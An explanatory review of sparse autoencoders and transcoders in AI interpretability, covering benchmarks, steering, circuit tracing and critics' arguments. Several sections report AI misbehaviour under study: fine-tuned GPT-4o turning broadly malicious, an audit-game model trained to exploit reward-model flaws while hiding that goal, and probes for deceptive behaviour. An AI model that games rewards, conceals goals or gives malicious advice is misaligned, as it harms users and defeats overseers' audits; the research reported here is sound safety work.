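After this project, the team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues say their own result wouldn't alone have justified the change. They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues' study, poor results for SAEs in steering, and an attempt to remove knowledge about biological weapons from a model, in which suppressing latents worked less well than other methods. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. The successes that included a fair comparison mostly involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that is probably easy to isolate with an SAE.

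A single failure is weak evidence against SAEs, because nobody knows in advance which tasks suit them. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, researchers should not have had such trouble finding tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It extended this judgement to related methods such as transcoders.

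The team kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour, and did not conclude that they don't work. It thought other people should continue to study the flaws of SAEs. It saw Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign and said it might return to the subject if someone made progress on the main problems. It also admitted that it struggled to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

### AxBench

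SAEs became famous for changing what a model writes, an ability that classification doesn't use. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both this ability and classification on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs. This should have favoured SAEs, since each concept came from a latent that supposedly represents it.

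GPT-4o mini wrote training texts that included each concept, and the Gemma model's ordinary replies served as texts without it, for a total of 144 examples per concept. The supervised methods learned from these. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of the texts without the concept from the average of the texts with it:

$$w = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

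where $P$ and $N$ are the activations from the two groups. To detect the concept, one projects a new activation onto $w$. To steer towards it, one adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model writes.

For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

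$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question therefore scores nothing. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

These are the averages over both models and both layers:

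| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trained changes to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
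| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The SAE did poorly on detection mostly because the descriptions of its good detectors pointed to the wrong concepts. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published descriptions and used the training examples to find the best latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Even so, 0.917 is barely above the score of a classifier that only counts words. That classifier does well because the machine-written examples use predictable vocabulary, which also means the detection test was fairly easy.

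Better detection did not improve steering in AxBench. The SAE score stayed about the same, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, scored even lower. The direction that best separates two groups of texts may not be the one that makes a model write about the subject. On the 9B model, no method that edits activations with a single direction came close to prompting, which just asks the model to include the concept. AxBench is therefore evidence against SAEs, but much of it is also evidence against single-direction steering. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels were partly responsible for the SAE results and suggest repeating the test with better ones.

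### Choosing better latents

Two later papers argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the texts that activate a latent are a poor guide to how well it will steer, and that its influence on the model's output is a much better one. Choosing latents by that influence closed most of the gap between SAEs and the baselines that had beaten them.

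Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated labels with ones that people had written. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then scored the match between latent and tag by

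$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of posts that the latent correctly identified, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. The weight $w$ adjusts for how common the tag is. With their settings, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag on 1% of posts. They suspect that this severity helps because a post may mention Europe briefly without having a "Europe" tag, and a heavy charge for false alarms favours a threshold high enough to ignore passing mentions. They discarded rare tags and latents with little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs.

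On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the original SAE result. They nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, but prompting had a higher overall score. When the researchers repeated AxBench's approach with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were as poor as the original SAE result.

In an example of a good result, which scored 1.5, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French as "bonsoir" with the "alcohol" latent turned up, then advised the user to drink responsibly. In a bad result, which scored zero, the "China" latent was turned up and Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing.

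Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once, so identifying what caused the improvement takes care. Sparser SAEs made little difference. Dropping the filter for influence on the output reduced the improvement only modestly, even though Arad and colleagues emphasize that filter. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain comes from picking more effective latents rather than describing them better. Jørgensen and Hansen also present tuning the strength for each latent as a difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report doing this in AxBench too, with fewer strengths and fewer instructions.

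The comparison with LoRA is also less direct than it looks. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, many of which were obscure or badly worded. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler concepts, and LoRA might have too. More importantly, AxBench tests whether each method can produce a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with every latent in a dictionary and keep the pairs that match best. Their result shows that some latents have the effect their labels predict, but not that a developer who needs to control a particular behaviour will find a latent for it. Their method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs.

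They don't recommend SAE steering for products, and describe it as controlled damage to the model. They think it is useful in research for checking whether a latent's label is right. A label that merely fits the dataset used to find it is unlikely to predict the effect of increasing the latent's activation.

Choosing which latents to use for steering remains an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the common practice of choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best option across several methods and tasks. Latents whose directions resemble that of a linear probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so selecting by correlation alone can miss useful pieces of a feature that the SAE has split. But training that probe requires labelled examples, which could be used to build a steering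 vector without an SAE.

### Why studies disagree

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of SAEs depends on the goal, the baseline, the labelled data available to each method, and the rest of the system around the SAE. For example, information about a text's language helps someone who wants a model to answer in Italian, but it hinders someone searching for documents on the same subject in any language, so one group used an SAE to remove it.

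In a benchmark for controlling the output language of Llama 3.1 8B, difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents, one of the largest gaps in the survey. The score combines whether the output is in the right language with whether the answer is relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to the SAE, because the two methods intervened at different layers. The wording of a test can also change the conclusion. In one study of sentiment classification with Gemma 2 2B, an SAE-based method improved the score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

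Methods can also differ in the information they use. One system corrects answers that irrelevant documents have made wrong, but it does this by adjusting the latents towards a correct answer that the researchers supply. Its success rate can't be compared with that of a system that has to find the error itself. Some methods for suppressing dangerous knowledge first check whether a request concerns the forbidden subject, and change latents only if it does. If these methods do less harm to the model's other abilities, the check may be the reason.

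Lamsiyah and colleagues propose experiments to separate these causes. Each dictionary would be combined with the same rules for selecting latents and deciding when to intervene, then compared with dense probes and ordinary steering vectors given equal labels and tuning. Until someone runs these experiments, they advise starting with a well-tuned linear probe when the target is known, and trying directions taken directly from the activations before training a dictionary. An SAE is easier to justify when people will reuse its latents for many different questions, or when they don't yet know what they are looking for.

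## Where have sparse autoencoders and their successors been useful?

SAEs did worse than simpler methods mostly on tasks where the researchers had named the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains why some groups have given up on SAEs while others keep getting good results. They think SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

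### Known and unknown concepts

Detection and steering tasks start with a given concept, as when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, whereas discovery tasks require the method to come up with candidate concepts, as when someone asks what makes people click on a headline. A familiar concept can still be "unknown" in this sense. For example, an editor who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts clicks.

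Peng and colleagues suggest why SAEs do worse at detecting or steering with known concepts. A reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activation, so a probe on latents starts at a disadvantage. SAE steering has to compete with prompting, which works well because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But a probe or a prompt needs a concept to start from, and an SAE supplies a list of concepts varied enough to be useful and short enough to search.

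Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text, which Movva and others published in 2025. The researchers train an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. They then use a statistical model to select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline. A language model compares texts that strongly activate each selected latent with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference. Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and that human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step to account for other variables that the researcher specifies. According to *Interpretable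 Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), social scientists have begun to use SAEs in this way.

The flaws of SAEs do less harm here. Once researchers have used a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks, a person or a language model can label the headlines directly and test it without the latent. Absorption might cause the researchers to miss a good hypothesis, but it shouldn't make a bad one pass the test. A success of this kind doesn't show that latents are the units a model computes with, because the SAE is only being used to describe a collection of texts.

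Other groups have applied the same method to the outputs of language models. One found that the larger of two OLMo2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another looked for what predicts raters' choices in chat models' training data, and found that the raters often preferred toxic replies.

The distinction fits most of the benchmark results, but it doesn't establish that SAEs beat the alternatives at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, used logistic regression to repeat their discovery about full stops in ChatGPT texts. Peng and colleagues also accept that SAEs are getting better at handling known concepts, citing Arad and colleagues' work on steering.

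Some tasks don't fit either category well, such as removing gender bias from a classifier trained on data in which every doctor is male. Gender is a known concept, but a probe for it needs examples in which gender and profession vary separately, and the data has none. An SAE may already have latents for gender that a person can recognise and remove. This is a good argument for using SAEs on a known concept, though a simple method that deletes tokens from the text later did well on a test of this kind.

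### Comparing a model before and after training

The best-known safety-relevant discovery concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Other bad training data has the same effect. After OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

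Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit bad behaviour and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their activity increased after fine-tuning. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, then kept the 10 that made it most misaligned without making it incoherent. Turning these latents down also made the fine-tuned models behave better.

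The most effective latent was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others were related to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Making a bad character more active is one way to produce bad car advice, but that character also gives bad answers on other subjects, which would explain why such narrow training has broad effects.

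The toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. It also gave an early warning, as its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case for an auditor. They already knew about the behaviour, could elicit it easily, and were comparing models separated by a short period of training. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. Someone who suspected nothing might therefore have found these latents by reading about 100 descriptions, but would still have needed a known behaviour to test which ones mattered. Fine-tuning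 on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, and this repair didn't require an SAE.

Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them progress faster than simpler methods did, but they don't report a controlled comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes other approaches to the same phenomenon, including a study in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space. The result is therefore well supported, but SAEs weren't the only way to reach it.

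*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison on other models and classified the latents that had changed most. Most of these latents were unrelated to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure. But latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active in every model, and latents for refusal and empathetic language became less active.

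The same approach can show what ordinary training changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model during training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Separately trained SAEs learn different latents, so the researchers trained one SAE on activations from the original model and all the later versions. The latents whose activity increased most were those for features such as arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the edges of mathematical formulas, while those for the people, objects and units in the problems became less active.

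Du and colleagues then added the amplified latents' directions to the original model. When answers had to be both correct and in the required format, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed only modestly when format didn't matter, so most of the early improvement came from putting answers in a form the grader could read. Much longer training did improve the reasoning itself, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

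In both studies, researchers found unknown concepts and then successfully steered with them. Peng and colleagues' distinction is therefore mainly about where a concept comes from, and an SAE can still help researchers act on a concept after they discover it.

### From states to computation

None of these studies shows how one latent leads to another. An SAE describes a model's state at one point, and Bushnaq and Chughtai objected that the same states are compatible with many different computations. Transcoders partly answer this objection. A transcoder has a sparse middle layer like an SAE's, but it takes the input to an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output.

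Bushnaq and Chughtai give an example of two networks with identical activations, one computing $x^2$ and the other $x^3$. The same SAE could be used for both, but a transcoder that imitated the whole calculation would have to differ between them, because for an input of 3 it would have to output 9 in the first network and 27 in the second.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

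$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists the activities of the latents that read from layer $k$, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ contains the directions they write at layer $\ell$. Models often repeat and strengthen a signal over several layers, and this design lets one latent stand for the whole series.

The researchers used the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a map of how the latents that are active on one prompt contribute to the model's next token. They did this in five steps:

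1. They ran the model on the prompt and replaced each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction. They added back whatever the transcoder got wrong as "error nodes", which have effects but no explanation.
2. They fixed the attention patterns, which determine the tokens that each attention head reads from, at their values in the original model. They did the same with the factors that rescale activations. With these fixed, the new version gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
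3. They calculated how much each latent contributes to each later one. The contribution is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the earlier latent's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
4. They removed the latents and connections that had little influence on the output. This typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.
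5. They grouped similar latents by hand and tested the resulting account by intervening on the original model.

Because the second step fixes the attention patterns and rescaling factors, the third step is simple addition. Suppose a "Dallas" latent has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a "Texas" latent, so it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. If everything else contributes −1, the Texas latent receives a total of 2 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

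### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In one test, they asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

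In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. The word "capital" activated latents that promote naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas latents to promote "Austin". Some Dallas latents also promoted "Austin" directly, which suggests memorisation, though the evidence for this was weaker.

The researchers then intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, but the latents for naming a capital changed little, and the model named other state capitals instead. When they replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, because changing the state changed the answer as expected.

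Researchers could have guessed that step and tested it with a linear probe. The graphs are more valuable when the mechanism is hard to guess. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "rabbit", the second line ended in "habit". The model was therefore choosing a rhyme in advance, although the researchers found such latents in only about half of the poems they examined. They say that many of their results surprised them, but they hadn't formally recorded their expectations beforehand.

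### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the published account covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the transcoder could replace the MLPs without correction for its errors. In a small 18-layer model, the version with the transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 latents active per token.

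For one representative graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% could be traced back this way, because a single missing latent can break a long chain.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the computation. When the researchers asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, it correctly chose B. The graph showed that the model chose B because information attached to that option marked it as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Anthropic later extended the method to trace where attention patterns come from.

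A transcoder can also produce the right output through different steps from the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of an intervention in their simplified version of the model matched those in the original fairly well one layer later, but diverged increasingly over further layers. Cross-layer transcoders may be especially prone to this problem because one latent can skip several steps. In a small logical network with a known mechanism, researchers found that the sparsity penalty could favour replacing a long chain of steps with several short ones. Because this bias is towards shorter chains, it is unlikely to have produced the intermediate step in the Dallas example, but a step's absence from a graph is only weak evidence that the model skips it.

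Transcoders also share problems with SAEs. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single latent was active for all of them. Such splitting is one reason they had to group latents by hand.

Other researchers could still build on the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs on open models, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

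### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the circuits of a model that others at Anthropic had created for an auditing game, in which investigators try to discover a goal that someone has trained into a model. This model's hidden goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Its developers first trained it on invented research describing these flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began exploiting flaws that it had encountered only in the invented research.

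One of the 10 million latents in a cross-layer transcoder was active almost only on descriptions of these flaws. But when the researchers gave the model 100 short questions or statements formatted as a conversation with an assistant, the latent was active on all of them, compared with only one without that formatting. Training had apparently tied the goal to the assistant character, so it was present in every conversation regardless of the subject.

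The latents also affected the model's behaviour. When asked for a poem, the model tended to add an extra verse about writing it. Suppressing the latents related to the flaws cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. In another test, the model listed some law schools, then told the user to call the emergency services if they saw a crime (42% of samples) or encouraged them to vote (56%). Suppressing the latents reduced these figures to 6% and 0%, respectively. The model had also been directly trained to recommend chocolate, but most of that effect came through routes other than these latents.

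The researchers already knew the goal, so the experiment shows how it influenced the model but not that an auditor would have discovered it this way. An auditor who didn't know the goal could still look for unexpected latents that are active in every conversation, which Lindsey and colleagues suggest as a way to examine a model's most ingrained traits. They warn that their method would quite likely miss an important safety problem, so finding nothing should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

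### What does a strong baseline count against?

A commenter on DeepMind's March 2025 announcement argued that many of the disappointing results were evidence against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular. If an ordinary classifier does a job as well as an SAE, there is less need for any method that explains the model's internals. The same is true if the classifier is a linear probe, because someone who uses a probe only to classify texts learns nothing about how the model works. A result is evidence against SAEs specifically when another interpretability technique does better, or when an SAE does badly at what it was designed to do, such as reconstructing activations.

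The commenter also thought DeepMind's test of harmful requests was a poor test of SAEs, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. The commenter thought a fairer test would let a person exclude latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant.

A member of DeepMind's team replied that an SAE with the right concepts should at least have come close to the dense probe, so the large gap was a sign that the SAE had failed to find them. The team also tested a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction, and the result partly supports this reply. But the information lost in reconstruction explains only part of the gap, and the commenter's explanation could account for some of the rest.

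Another member of the team compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way of sorting unlabelled data into groups. Clustering is useful for a first look at unfamiliar data, but it often draws boundaries in odd places, and a supervised method usually works better once someone has a hypothesis. This is close to Peng and colleagues' position, with the reservation that studying a model's outputs might generate equally good hypotheses without training an SAE.

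The commenter accepted the comparison with clustering and had never expected SAEs to provide a complete list of features. On this view, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and incomplete interpretability should already be useful. Researchers who had hoped for a complete list had more reason to be disappointed.

Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, argues that the disappointment has gone too far. SAEs already find many interpretable concepts, Garriga-Alonso argues, and researchers have left plenty of improvements untried, such as using earlier tokens to help choose which latents should be active. Garriga-Alonso also knows the method's faults, having co-written the papers on hedging and incorrect L0, and says that SAEs were no help in earlier research on small recurrent networks. Garriga-Alonso reads Heap and colleagues'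 results on random networks mainly as a sign that automated descriptions are poor, and expects these descriptions to improve as language models do.

Garriga-Alonso points out that error nodes, which represent what SAEs fail to reconstruct, show whether the missing part matters to a particular circuit. This makes incomplete dictionaries safer to use, but it doesn't fill the gaps. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a malware request written in scrambled spelling and mixed capitals, almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

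Garriga-Alonso's argument for continuing also depends on the claim that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully. Lee Sharkey's group, which had helped introduce SAEs, came to doubt the view of concepts that SAEs are based on and started decomposing weights instead.

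## Why do critics say the field relied too much on one method?

Some critics argue that more researchers should have worked on alternatives to SAEs, such as Sharkey's, from the start. This complaint is different from the claims that SAEs are flawed or that mechanistic interpretability is misguided, though people often confuse the three. Even if SAEs are flawed, they may deserve most of the field's effort if the alternatives are worse, and too many researchers can work on a method that is good. A critic may also want mechanistic interpretability to succeed and object to the time spent on SAEs for that reason.

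### How concentrated was the research?

SAEs attracted a lot of work. Lamsiyah and colleagues found 194 candidate studies for their survey and included 138, mostly from 2024 to 2026. But they were looking for work on SAEs, so their count doesn't show what share of interpretability research used other methods. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering models. That estimate doesn't separate out work on SAEs, and the papers listed in the entry use many methods.

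The big companies' research agendas are better evidence that the field concentrated on SAEs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all trained very large SAEs within a few months of each other. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier, superposition, the problem SAEs were supposed to solve, would have topped the list of open problems. When DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs in March 2025, it speculated that the field had overinvested in them.

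Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create AxBench, wrote in August 2024 that the field was converging on SAEs too early, without a record of successes to justify neglecting other options. He later recalled meeting junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach. This is one person's recollection, and Potts works on competing methods. The evidence suggests that SAEs dominated the leading companies' plans and much of the conversation, but it doesn't show what fraction of researchers worked on them.

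### Casper's predictions

In early 2023, before SAEs took off, MIT researcher Stephen Casper criticized the field's narrowness in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He accused mechanistic interpretability researchers of picking their best examples, studying toy problems, relying on human effort that wouldn't scale, and rarely producing anything an engineer could use.

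A survey Casper co-wrote has 21 subsections on ways to study the insides of networks. Casper pointed out in *EIS V* (2023) that only one was about circuits, the approach most popular among safety researchers. Casper thought such a small, close-knit community should make "less-correlated bets". On the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper asked for a mix of engineering and basic science.

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper predicted what the paper would contain:

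| Possible result | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People find that the inputs activating a latent look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked latents up or down has the expected effect | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| Running the model through an SAE removes unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No |
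| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| They find and fix one that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| The SAE detects unusual inputs by their reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that perturbs the latents | 10% | No |
| Edits that researchers didn't choose to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), written on the day the paper appeared, praised the paper's experiments but said it had fallen short of expectations. Casper gave the paper $1 - p$ points for each predicted result that happened and $-p$ for each that didn't, where $p$ is the predicted probability. The total is the number of results that happened minus the expected number, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

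That is a small shortfall, since Casper's probabilities imply about a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven results would happen, if they were independent. The pattern in the table is more informative than the score. Earlier papers had already done the three things that happened, and none of them required SAEs to do a job better than existing methods.

The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* gave researchers another year to reach that total, using any model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Its creator settled it as "no" in June 2025 after inviting objections. Eight out of ten was a high threshold, so the result doesn't show how many of the remaining seven anyone had achieved.

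One commenter replied to Casper that it was important to know whether SAEs worked on large models at all. Outsiders could compare SAEs with baselines, but only a company like Anthropic could run the scaling experiment. This is a reasonable division of labour, and outsiders did later run many of the comparisons, but it meant that people were enthusiastic about SAEs for most of a year before much of that evidence arrived.

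Casper also worried about "safety washing", in which a company presents its research as more useful for safety than it is. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. Commenters objected that the false claim was the firm's fault, since Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained to be done. Casper largely agreed but thought broad claims about interpretable features had contributed to the misconception.

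Casper didn't expect SAEs to fail. In October 2024, forecasters gave a 63% chance that an SAE or a similar method would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and Casper thought that estimate was too low.

### How much of a model's performance can anyone explain?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more doubtful about SAEs themselves. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 discussion, Greenblatt said that researchers couldn't yet explain much of what makes models perform well, even after the first encouraging SAE results. A few months later, Sharkey published Sparsify, a research agenda that used SAEs as a building block for reverse-engineering whole networks. Greenblatt replied that the agenda seemed to be based on the assumption that SAEs worked well at their stated purpose, and offered to bet against it.

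The proposed bet was that mild changes to SAEs would not let researchers write short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of a component's "training compute". To measure this, researchers replace the component's activity with the explanation's predictions, which makes the model worse. They then estimate how much worse the model would be if this were done throughout, and how much less training would have made it equally bad.

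Greenblatt's test is strict because models improve slowly as training compute increases. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is its training compute. Then a model with 75% of the compute has a loss only 1.4% higher, since $0.75^{-0.05} \approx 1.014$, and an explanation that raised the loss by 2% would fail. OpenAI reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through its largest SAE reduced the model's performance to about that of one trained with a tenth of the compute. Greenblatt's test is harder than OpenAI's because the activity has to be predicted from written explanations, whereas OpenAI used the latents' actual values.

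Sharkey answered that SAEs might not be the final solution but were the best tool available for this ambitious goal, and that scientists often learn a lot by pushing an imperfect tool to its limits. The agenda had included a call for better methods. Sharkey also asked whether Greenblatt's real objection was to the goal.

Greenblatt worried that so many people were doing this kind of work in the belief that it was much further along than it was. Despite putting the chance of complete success at about 5% before AI massively speeds up the research, Greenblatt saw no clear reason why a full explanation was impossible and considered the work a decent bet overall.

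### Lessons from older research

Critics also say that researchers repeated others' mistakes. Casper pointed out that machine-learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and that a 2016 paper used the word "superposition" for the way word vectors combine several meanings. Safety researchers built a separate literature with its own vocabulary, so the two groups learned little from each other's work on similar problems. Some commenters thought Casper overstated the overlap, and one argued that reframing an old problem can be valuable in itself.

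The complaint is more serious when it concerns errors in method. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. Years before the SAE boom, researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random numbers. In a 2025 paper, Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs by testing them on random transformers.

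In 2021, another group found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear theme. In a different collection of texts, the sentences that activated it most had a different theme. Casper criticised Anthropic's 2024 paper for not discussing this "interpretability illusion", since people who label latents from their strongest examples can make the same mistake.

The older lessons were therefore relevant, and SAE researchers hadn't completely ignored them. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on their one-layer model in 2023, but researchers didn't routinely run it on larger models.

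### Starting from the top

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's criticism extends well beyond SAEs. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that language models are complex systems, in which enormous numbers of weakly connected parts produce behaviour that no part has alone. They think researchers shouldn't try to understand a model by starting from its neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules.

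They also argue that a full explanation can't be short. A large model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph captured everything the model does, a much smaller model could do the same job. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Third, they point to the field's record. Besides saliency maps and SAEs, they cite a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. After months of intensive work, researchers identified components involved in one task, but those components explained less of the model's behaviour when the task's format changed slightly.

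Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers start with a high-level property such as honesty, find a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with it, then measure or change that pattern. They don't need to know how individual neurons produce the pattern. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the approach has already helped researchers make models more honest, remove dangerous knowledge and defend against attacks.

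DeepMind's experiment with harmful requests partly supports the critics, because the linear probe that beat the SAE also starts from a high-level property. But their point about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering. A single direction for honesty compresses the model far more than an SAE does, and it may miss kinds of dishonesty that weren't in the examples used to find it.

The argument about length is a strong objection to trying to explain a whole model in a form one person can grasp, but a weaker one to explaining particular behaviours, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they traced how Claude worked out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

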